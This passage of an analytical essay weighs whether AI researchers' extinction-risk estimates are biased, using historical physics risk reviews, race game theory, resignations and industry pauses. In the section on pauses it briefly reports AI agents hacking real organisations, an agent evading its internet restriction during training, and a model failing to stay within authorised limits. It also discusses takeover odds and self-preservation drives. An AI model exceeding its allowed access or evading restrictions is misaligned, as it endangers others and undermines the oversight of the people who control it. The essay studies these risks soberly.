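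Money could have the same effect as pride. An engineer paid in shares would lose a fortune if she persuaded everyone that her company should stop. But if pay greatly lowered people's estimates, those with the most to lose should give the lowest numbers, and they don't. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned figures of about 10–25% for an AI catastrophe while pressing ahead with their businesses. People with a huge financial stake can therefore still acknowledge a large risk, but these three might have said 50% if they had owned nothing, so their figures don't prove that they are unbiased.

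Reputation may matter more to academics than pay. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and some described how their colleagues talked about AI that improves itself. Company researchers said that their leaders encouraged talk about it. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics kept quiet for fear of losing funding. A professor said that people in academia assume you don't know enough if you aren't criticising.

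Fear of ridicule mainly affects what people say in public, and an anonymous survey should remove much of that effect. But the fear can also affect what they believe, because a young researcher who never hears a respected colleague take the danger seriously may reasonably conclude that the concern is unfounded.

### Dismissing arguments they haven't studied

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger writes in *Facing AI extinction* (*New Scientist*, 2023) that he knew the arguments about power-seeking machines before 2012 but assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he decided that they were unconcerned mainly for cultural and historical reasons. AI had disappointed people so many times that researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and had turned to narrower problems such as self-driving cars. They dismissed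 outsiders who raised the alarm as ignorant, though in his experience AI researchers often did not know the arguments themselves.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. He asked how well they knew "instrumental convergence", the claim in the extinction argument that nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on. 63% had at most heard of the term. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) A third were similarly unfamiliar with the "alignment problem", the difficulty of making an AI pursue what people want.

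These figures look worse than they are. In the same survey, 41% were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning, so some of the ignorance reflects ordinary specialisation. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. About half the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence means.

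Field found that people who knew the term better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry may also lead to familiarity rather than result from it, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. About a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risk as part of their job. Including them would produce some correlation even if reading had no effect on anyone else.

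A better test is to teach people the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Field gave each participant either an excerpt from Russell, Bill Joy's essay, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly moved, and the small shifts could have been due to chance. Some readers explained why they resisted, including one who complained that the text extrapolated naively from a graph and that anyone who could predict the future that way would be rich from the stock market.

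Longer conversations seem to have had more effect. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two large conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates put the main arguments to them and contacted them again about five or six months later. At that point, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. They may have been polite to the interviewer, and a change in their beliefs doesn't necessarily mean they became more worried. But the result suggests that many of them had dismissed or ignored the subject without thinking it through.

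Many of Gates's interviewees still rejected the arguments after hearing them. Some expected engineers to catch any problem in testing, and others thought nobody would give a machine a goal that would cause trouble. A critic can dispute these answers but can't attribute them to ignorance of the question.

Either side can also be accused of ignorance. The safety researchers in Field's survey knew less than the others about some technical aspects of machine learning. A sceptic could say that they fear future machines because they don't understand current ones well enough.

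### Who joins and who leaves

A group can become biased without any of its members reasoning badly. Suppose that half of a hundred graduates put the risk of extinction at 2% and the other half at 20%, for an average of 11%. If 40 of the less worried graduates go into AI but only 20 of the more worried ones do, the average in the field will be 8%, even though nobody has changed their mind or been dishonest. This is a selection effect, and resignations can strengthen it. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with his warning, the remaining staff were presumably slightly less worried on average.

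But some people join AI companies because they are afraid of AI. If a company with a reputation for safety hired 10 of the calm graduates and 30 of the worried ones, its staff would put the risk at 15.5% on average, compared with 11% for all hundred graduates. So selection could make AI researchers as a whole too calm but the staff of one company too worried.

Company researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for the companies building the most capable systems. These people believe that AI will become extremely powerful, which could make them more hopeful or more frightened. This movement may not be the main reason that company staff and academics disagree, because experience may have changed the minds of company staff after they joined. One former company researcher said that people inside had watched AI improve for years and had seen one objection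 after another turn out to be false.

To find out whether people who join the field start out more or less worried about extinction than those who don't, someone would have to ask students about the risk before they chose a career and then track who became AI researchers. Comparing current researchers with outsiders can't separate what people believed when they joined from what they learned afterwards.

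### Reasons to exaggerate the risk

The same suspicions apply to people who warn of extinction. A safety researcher has built a career on the danger, and if it turned out to be imaginary, she would have wasted years of work and might lose her job. She probably also chose the subject because she was already worried. AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* acknowledges this problem. The organization approached researchers it knew or had heard of, and everyone it interviewed was concerned about the risk and spent at least part of their working time trying to reduce it. They had studied the evidence more closely than most people, but they were also the most likely to have been convinced by it.

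Even the research on bias comes largely from people who worry about AI. Field ran his survey during a fellowship on AI safety, and found some of his respondents among the other fellows. Krueger, who had already accused his colleagues of ignorance, helped write the interview study. Their numbers may be accurate, but Field chose to test experts on the vocabulary of AI safety, and a sceptic might have tested the safety researchers on failed predictions about AI.

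Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed pointed out that AI companies depend on investors and so have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. This could inflate estimates of extinction risk, since more capable AI is usually more dangerous. Talk of extinction itself less clearly helps a company, because it also gives governments a reason to shut the company down.

Bengio includes himself among those who may be biased, and asks everyone with a strong position to examine the feelings behind it. He also describes a disagreement that had little to do with self-interest. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction about a 10% chance of working, and thought the conservative thing was to play the possibility down. His colleague Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would work and take every precaution. Fermi's approach makes sense for announcing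 discoveries, where scientists shouldn't claim more than they can prove, but it is a bad approach to safety because proof of a danger may come too late. An AI researcher who has spent her career following it might ignore a 10% risk out of professional habit rather than self-interest.

### How physicists judged their own experiments

Physicists have asked several times whether their own work might destroy the world. In two cases, the first atomic bomb and a new particle collider, they were better at working out the physics than at deciding how much risk to accept.

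During the Second World War, J. Robert Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, another leader of the American bomb project, of a fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The heat of a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy they released could heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction. But electrons in very hot air also give off radiation, so the reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than radiation carries it away.

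The three physicists who examined the danger compared the two rates. Where they were unsure, for example about how readily nitrogen nuclei react, they chose the more dangerous assumption. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The physicists admitted that the reaction might conceivably spread in a more complicated way that their analysis didn't cover. This is a good model of how to examine a danger from one's own work, although all three worked for the project and their written report dates from 1946, the year after the first test.

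Compton's account of the decision is less reassuring. In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported that he said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He had supposedly set a limit on the odds of catastrophe and gone ahead because the calculated odds were slightly below it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) gives the limit as three in a million, while *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan) gives it as one in three million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected loss at the limit would have been about 7,000 lives by Kent's figure and about 770 by Horgan's.

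Neither figure could have come from the physicists' analysis, which didn't estimate a probability. When Kent asked Hans Bethe, who was central to the theoretical work at Los Alamos, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain the atmosphere wouldn't catch fire. Before the test, he worried about whether the bomb's initiator would work, because he had helped to design it. Buck may have misunderstood Compton, but Kent thinks Compton probably did say what she reported, because he seems never to have corrected her. If so, one of the project's leaders was willing to accept a small chance of ending the world, and wrongly believed that someone had calculated it.

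The collider case began in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would create black holes. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed this idea but mentioned "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of a new form of matter. A strangelet of the wrong kind might absorb ordinary nuclei one after another until it had consumed the Earth.

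That could happen only if strangelets existed, were reasonably stable and carried a negative charge, and if the collider could make them. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who thought that theory strongly favoured a positive charge and that the collider was exceedingly unlikely to make strangelets anyway.

Two teams of physicists reviewed the danger, one for Brookhaven and one from the European laboratory CERN. Besides theoretical arguments, they had evidence from nature. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. The reviewers used facts like this to calculate upper limits on the probability of disaster.

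Both teams then badly misread their own upper limits on the risk. The Brookhaven team wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a risk that large would have meant 600,000 expected deaths. The CERN team's main limit was 1 in 50 million over the collider's planned ten years, or 120 expected deaths. The team concluded that the collider could run safely for 500 million years, but over that time its own limit allowed a more than even chance that the Earth would be destroyed. Kent believes that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. The leader of the CERN panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

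After Kent objected, the Brookhaven team removed its reassurances and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. By then, journalists had lost interest and, as Kent understands it, the US government had approved the experiment partly on the strength of the original version. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003. All these mistakes made the collider look safer than the limits showed, which is what one would expect from people who wanted it to run. But physicists with no training in risk analysis could have made the same mistakes even if they didn't care whether it ran.

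Yet the reviewers were probably right that the collider was safe. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, says that the flaws he found in the empirical limits don't affect the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets. He later added that if present theory is correct, the risk is exactly zero. Anyone who concluded from the reviewers' bias that the collider was dangerous would have been further from the truth than the reviewers were.

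The physicists could rely on the laws of physics, which predict how fast hot air loses energy, and on natural experiments, such as cosmic rays striking the Moon. AI researchers have no established law that predicts what a superhuman AI would want and no natural experiment to study, so nobody can calculate a convincing upper limit on the risk. This makes bias both more important and harder to correct, because an outsider can't check a hunch the way Kent checked the reviewers' arithmetic.

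AI developers could still adopt Kent's main proposals, which were to agree on an acceptable level of risk well before an experiment and to include experts with no stake in it. But it is hard to find people who understand the most capable AI systems and have no stake in the answer, because safety researchers have a stake too. Without such reviewers, a critic may still be able to show that a researcher's estimate of 1% comes from wishful thinking. That would be a good reason to stop relying on the estimate, but the true figure could be 0.1% or 30%.

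## Curiosity, competition and the choice to stay or leave

Some researchers put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and still build AI. Critics attribute this to zeal or indifference. The oldest defence is that scientists build things because they are curious.

### Curiosity

In 1954, J. Robert Oppenheimer told a government hearing why he had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had advised against a crash programme to build one, partly on moral grounds, but in 1951 other physicists found a much better design. He said that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded, as had happened with the atomic bomb.

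Geoffrey Hinton said something similar to Nick Bostrom in 2015, in a conversation that *The New Yorker* reported. Hinton said he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He wasn't talking about extinction, and he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070.

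Someone can want to find out whether a machine can think without wanting anybody dead or revering the machine, so curiosity is a good answer to the charges of malice and religious zeal. But it is a weak answer to the charge of giving the risk too little weight, because both men saw a serious danger and went ahead anyway.

Curiosity can even cause researchers to underweight the risk. The researcher who expected to gain 0.25 of a life from success would accept a 20% risk of extinction. If 0.05 of that gain is the satisfaction of solving the problem, her threshold without it would be 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. Curiosity therefore makes her willing to accept about 3 more percentage points of risk, which the other 8.3 billion people would share without getting any of the satisfaction.

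Curiosity can also lead people to build something before deciding what to do about it. After the first atomic bombs, governments still had time to argue about what to do with the next ones. If a superhuman AI can resist being switched off, people may not have that chance once it is built. *Making Sense of the Death Race* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) quotes an extreme example of curiosity from Elon Musk in June 2025. He thought AI would probably be good for humanity, but had partly reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

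But a curious researcher could study other fascinating problems, like how a neural network arrives at its answers or how to make one honest. A researcher who insists on building the most capable system in the world probably wants something besides knowledge, such as the system's benefits, the money or the glory of being first.

### Reasons for staying

Jasmine Sun asked the researchers she interviewed why they were building something they thought might do terrible harm. She told Qureshi that she probably wouldn't build it herself if she thought it had a 10% chance of killing everybody. The researchers hoped for a better world, a reason that depends on how large the benefits are, but they also gave reasons that would apply even to someone who wished nobody would build superhuman AI. Several of these are also in Daniel_Eth's 2023 list.

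One argument for staying in the field is that the researcher's own work is harmless. This is true only if her results don't help anyone build more dangerous systems, whatever she intended them for. It is probably true for the designer of a statistics language. But harmful uses can be hard to foresee. Google researchers tested the transformer mainly on translation when they introduced it in 2017, and it became the basis of nearly all large language models.

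Daniel_Eth also mentions researchers who think human-level AI is so far away that they can safely keep working for now. That is safe only if they can recognise when it is getting close, and then stop. Even Yoshua Bengio didn't recognise that it was getting close until ChatGPT appeared. Researchers at frontier companies can't easily give this reason in 2026, because the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research.

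Sun was more disturbed by the belief that a competitor will build superintelligence anyway than by the hope of a better world. That reason for staying holds only if others would build it just as soon and just as dangerously without the researcher. If her leaving delayed it by a month, safety researchers would have another month to work.

Sun also says that companies offer some researchers pay packages worth $100 million because so few people can do the work. Those researchers can't easily argue that someone else could take their place. But a company might pay that much to hire someone away from a rival, which affects who is ahead more than how fast the whole field moves. The replacement argument is stronger for junior staff. A friend of Sun's, a doctoral student at Berkeley, told her that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early to get jobs at AI companies.

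Some researchers go further and say it is better for them to build superhuman AI than for someone else to. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a company that presents itself as the more responsible one. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke explains why someone who sincerely believes in the danger might feel obliged to be first. If AI can rapidly improve itself, the first company to build such an AI will soon be far ahead, and its AI could stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

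This argument holds only if three things are true. First, the company must be safer than its rivals. If three companies each believe they are the safest, at least two are wrong. Second, winning must give it the power to stop the others, which it won't if several companies improve at about the same pace. Third, its entry into the race must not speed everyone up so much that the extra danger outweighs the benefit of its greater care.

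Goedecke claims in his post that AI researchers sincerely fear extinction, but he uses "AI researcher" to mean someone who thinks AI might kill everyone. That makes his claim true by definition, so it can't show how many people in the field share the fear. He is more convincing when he says the fear isn't a marketing campaign, since people were publishing papers about it long before there was anything to sell.

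A researcher may also stay because she can make AI safer from inside. This works only if her employer listens to her, nobody else would do the work as well, and the work itself doesn't make AI more dangerous. The last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for making AI do what people want by training it on their ratings of its answers. According to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, it was a key technique in making ChatGPT possible. The method therefore also helped to set off the race.

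Several people who tried to work from inside have given up. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, left in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2025) reports that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's new products, resigned in October 2026 because the company's "culture is broken", according to Milmo (2026) in *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning*. Their complaints are evidence that safety staff at OpenAI had too little influence. But people who feel their employer listens to them have less reason to resign, so departures alone can't show how often working from inside succeeds.

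The last reason for staying is self-protection. The "permanent underclass" joke reflects a fear that people without shares in AI companies will have no economic power. That fear may be reasonable, but it only explains why someone stays and doesn't justify putting everyone else at risk. The shares would also be worthless if AI killed everyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on extinction from AI, and Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky founded, accept that incentives like these play a part but think people exaggerate it. They suspect that researchers have got used to the danger. Structural engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will fail seriously over fifty years. The 10% risk of catastrophe that some people quote for AI is 10,000 times as high, and it is a risk to civilisation. Anaesthetists once got used to a danger too. For more than two decades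 after the 1950s, between 1 and 10 patients died in every 10,000 operations, because the doctors thought this rate was low and didn't look hard for ways to reduce it. The rate later fell about a hundredfold.

They also suspect that some of the reasons researchers give are excuses. According to them, AI researchers now say China will build superintelligence if America doesn't, but nobody said this when OpenAI began. In their view, someone who truly feared both outcomes would at least suggest a treaty. They acknowledge that they are guessing at what other people think. A reason can also be good even if someone thinks of it late, and Chinese companies are much stronger competitors now than in 2015.

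### How a race can trap people who want to stop

The argument from competition is easiest to assess with numbers. Suppose that two developers, A and B, each choose whether to build superhuman AI or halt. Each would lose 100 if humanity went extinct. If humanity survives, the winner of the race gains 30 and the loser loses 10, because the winner has power over the loser. The risk of extinction is 20% if only one of them builds. If both build, they hurry, so the risk rises to 30%, and each has an even chance of winning.

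A developer that builds alone can expect 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100, or 4. The other developer, which halts, can expect −0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −28. If both build, each gains 10 on average if they survive, so each can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100, or −23.

| | B halts | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −28, B: 4 |
| A builds | A: 4, B: −28 | A: −23, B: −23 |

Both developers would much rather halt together than race. But if B halts, A gains 4 by building, and if B builds, A loses 23 by building and 28 by halting. A does better to build whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so they race and each can expect to lose 23. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The developers race even though both have judged the odds correctly and care about their own survival. However, neither has taken account of everyone else, who would share the risk without any chance of winning.

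The trap depends on the numbers. If a second builder would raise the risk from 20% to more than about 35%, A would do better to halt even if B built. A greater danger can also make a joint halt easier. Suppose the technology is more dangerous than they thought, and the risk is 30% with one builder and 40% with two. Building alone is then worth −9, so neither developer wants to do it. Each would still build if it expected the other to, since racing would be worth −34 and halting −37, but both could stop if each trusted the other to stop.

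Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached much the same conclusion in a 2025 model of the race, but Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a greater danger won't stop a race that has already begun. In his model, each player must decide whether to launch before its rival does. Let q be the chance that the launch goes well, W the prize, I the cost of building and D the loss to each player from a disaster. If the winner takes everything, the player that launches first can expect

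qW − (1 − q)D − I,

and the player that waits can expect

−(1 − q)D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. The player launches if qW is greater than I, however terrible the disaster would be.

For example, let q be 80%, I be 10 and D be 100. A player will launch first if the prize exceeds 12.5, but launching is worthwhile for its own sake only if the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the gap between these values the "suicide region". With a prize of 25, a player that launches can expect to lose 10, but it launches anyway because it would expect to lose 20 by waiting. If D doubles to 200, the region stretches from 12.5 to 62.5, so a worse disaster doesn't deter anyone but makes more of the launches irrational for the players as a group.

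The disaster cancels out only if the rival would launch anyway and be no more careful, so that the player that waits faces the same danger as if it had launched. Suppose instead that if one player waited, the rival would take longer too, and its launch would have a 90% chance of going well. With a prize of 25 and D at 100, launching and waiting would each have an expected loss of 10. With D at 200, the expected loss would be 30 from launching and only 20 from waiting, so the worse disaster would now be a reason to wait. Tan's model is therefore most useful for the last days of a race between rivals who can't communicate, and less useful for deciding whether a company should have joined the race years earlier.

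Tan also considers a player that believes its rival is less careful. Suppose it gives its own launch an 80% chance of going well and its rival's only 70%. With D at 200, it will launch even if the prize is worth nothing, because it expects to lose 50 by launching and 60 by letting its rival go first. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium", and it grows with D. The people most afraid of extinction may therefore be the keenest to build, if they distrust their rivals enough, and a critic who saw only their behaviour might conclude that they didn't care about the risk.

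One way out, according to the same model, is to make losing less painful. In the example with D at 100, if the winner had to give 40% of the prize to the loser, neither player would launch unless launching were worthwhile for its own sake. But somebody would have to enforce the deal against a company that had just acquired the most powerful technology in the world.

### Leaving Anthropic

Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The purpose of that work is to make models more capable, so he couldn't have defended it as harmless.

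Coxon thought that neither company was acting responsibly, but that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes better than OpenAI's. Nolan reports that Anthropic's staff were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. If Coxon is right, OpenAI's staff underweight the risk because they haven't thought about it enough, but Anthropic's staff might not be underweighting it. They would be like a player with a saviour premium, and whether they were right to build AI would depend on how much safer they really were than their rivals.

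He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared it would have to, because a company under pressure to race must eventually cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on. Such paranoia would inflate the saviour premium, since a developer that overestimates its rivals' recklessness will race when it ought to wait.

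Osterhout (2026) reports in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* that the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". But Coxon told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months. That is still a short time to judge a company's culture, though he had known OpenAI for much longer.

Leaving cost Coxon money, because Anthropic employees don't own any of their shares until they have worked there for six months, and he left two months before that. Axios notes that other researchers who had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and presumably kept their shares. Coxon still had shares in OpenAI, but a public outcry about extinction was more likely to reduce their value than to increase it. In November, Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. All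 this makes it hard to believe that his warning was a marketing stunt, but sincere people are often wrong, so it doesn't show that his estimate of the danger is right.

Two of his colleagues agreed with him publicly and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who put the risk above 10%, added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called a risk of at least 10% "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

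Hubinger, Marks and Coxon could hold the same beliefs and still sensibly make different choices. Hubinger and Marks work on safety, so they can argue that their work reduces the danger, whereas Coxon's made models more powerful. But that argument works for Hubinger only if Anthropic finds the plan it lacks, or stops if it doesn't. If the company would build superintelligence either way, he may be giving it a reputation for caution that helps it attract staff and customers.

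Christiano was worried about OpenAI but chose to join the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, the month of his warning about losing control of AI. He also sits on its Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety practices across OpenAI, so he has more power to change what the company does than most employees. In lectures that November, speaking for himself and not for the board, he said that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip, and that they should probably slow down now.

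Many resignations have had little to do with extinction. CNN (2026) reported a wave of them in February, when the former head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team warned that "the world is in peril" and a researcher leaving OpenAI complained about technology that could manipulate its users. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after Google signed a Pentagon deal that he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). Counting all these departures would overstate how many researchers have left because of extinction risk.

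### Asking to slow down together

In July, six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they didn't ask for a pause.

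akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signers on 28 July, when it had 1,134 names or anonymous entries. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The number had passed 1,300 by September. The signers included Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Fortune (2026) reported. So the wish for a way to slow down isn't confined to safety researchers or disgruntled junior staff.

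Most of them sacrificed very little by signing. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, and Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Nobody had to stop work, give up pay or promise to do anything. Yet 267 people, nearly a quarter of the list that day, signed anonymously, so some of them may have thought signing could harm them.

The statement is better evidence against fatalism, because someone certain that the future of AI was fixed would have no reason to ask for tools to control its pace. The statement also fits the payoff table, in which both developers would prefer a joint halt but neither will stop alone, so they need an outsider to enforce an agreement. But a developer that didn't intend to stop could also sign the statement to look responsible.

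Amodei went further on 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and getting countries to cooperate. He committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By November, OpenAI had evaluators that Zvi described as "somewhat embedded".

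Evaluators can make a company more honest about its risks, but they don't slow it down unless it agrees to act on what they find. The parts of Amodei's plan that would slow everyone down depend on other people. He may sincerely want them, since a company that expects to lose from a race would want a joint halt. But the leader of a race also has a selfish reason to propose that everyone slow down, because doing so would preserve its lead. Amodei could show which motive he has by publicly stating the conditions under which Anthropic would stop and letting outsiders check whether they had been met.

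The employees had asked the US government for help, but Donald Trump dismissed the need for a slowdown and said that American companies must race ahead or lose to China. NDTV reports that Turner thinks no single company can solve the problem and that the United States and China will have to coordinate, but that he also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic should each slow down on their own.

### The pauses

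OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some work in 2026. After its agents hacked into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into real organisations during tests, halted outside tests of their hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

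OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing nearly all training and testing in which its most capable models could use outside tools, after an agent got round a restriction on its internet access during training. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

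These decisions are stronger evidence than signatures, because a company loses some of its lead every week it doesn't train, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. The pauses also undermine the claim that nobody can stop without losing the race, since both companies stopped for weeks and remained among the leaders. But they paused at about the same time, so they wouldn't have lost much ground to each other. A long pause by only one of them might have turned out differently.

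Most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong. Pausing after an accident is better than ignoring it, but it doesn't show that a company would stop because of a forecast. A security engineer who gave no thought to extinction would also shut down a system that had broken into someone else's computers. In Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, security experts argue that the incidents call for tighter oversight, not panic. Waiting for an accident works only if people can recover from it. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company will act on test results before a product harms the public.

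The pauses were also short. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow the industry. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had begun training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model. By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and begun selling shares to the public.

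Anthropic used 94 of the 335 pages of its prospectus for warnings, including one that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Companies must tell investors about serious risks or face lawsuits, so that warning may reflect lawyers' advice more than researchers' beliefs.

A longer pause would carry a risk of theft. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) discusses an interview in which Christiano said that if a company built a very powerful AI and then delayed using it, there was a good chance that someone would steal the system or the methods for building it. He wants companies to stop improving the algorithms behind the most capable AI until their security and alignment methods are good enough. A company that slowed down only after building a dangerous system would also have to protect it from theft.

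Companies would also need a way to tell whether their rivals had slowed down. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in late November, OpenAI published figures showing how well its models had learned to predict text over time. OpenAI asked other companies to do the same and proposed using the figures to measure the pace of progress. If outsiders could check the figures, each company would have less reason to race out of fear that others were secretly racing.

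## Whether the expected benefits could justify the risk

A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% may build superhuman AI anyway because she expects the benefits to outweigh the danger. This defence would hold even if she had no competitors. If she is right, the people who want her to stop are mistaken.

### What people hope to gain

The boldest hopes are for medicine. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure every disease and give old people back the health of their youth. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* describes a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei imagined AI producing a century of scientific progress in a decade. People also hope that AI will make the world much richer and protect it from other disasters, such as wars and engineered diseases.

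Nobody can directly test whether superhuman AI would bring the expected benefits until somebody builds it. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) points out that scientists already use AI to study protein folding and discover drugs, but those systems are far from superhuman. Most of the evidence for the larger benefits therefore comes from forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts that a panel of experts made in June and July 2026 for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best humans by 2030. The typical expert thought that American life expectancy, now 79, would reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid. The typical expert also expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill a combined 1.65 million people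 in 2050 with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would make much difference soon, because poverty and bad health systems keep these death rates high.

The typical expert also expected rapid AI progress to raise economic growth in rich countries from about 2% a year to 5% by 2050. But the forecasters thought people would be only slightly more satisfied with their lives. On a scale from 0 to 10, the world average was 5.44 in 2025, and most of the typical forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, however fast AI advanced.

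The hope that AI will protect humanity has the least support. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. With rapid progress, the typical expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. With slow progress, the typical expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 2% and attributed about 30% of the total danger to AI, which implies a total of roughly 7%. Typical answers to separate questions can't always be combined exactly, but these experts seem to expect rapid progress to add more danger than it removes. Nielsen (2025), a researcher at the Astera Institute, suggests one reason: a superintelligence would make it easier for people to create other dangerous technologies, even if it never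 escaped human control.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones calculates how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. He imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it runs. The 10% is about five times the usual American growth rate, and he admits the 1% is "completely made up".

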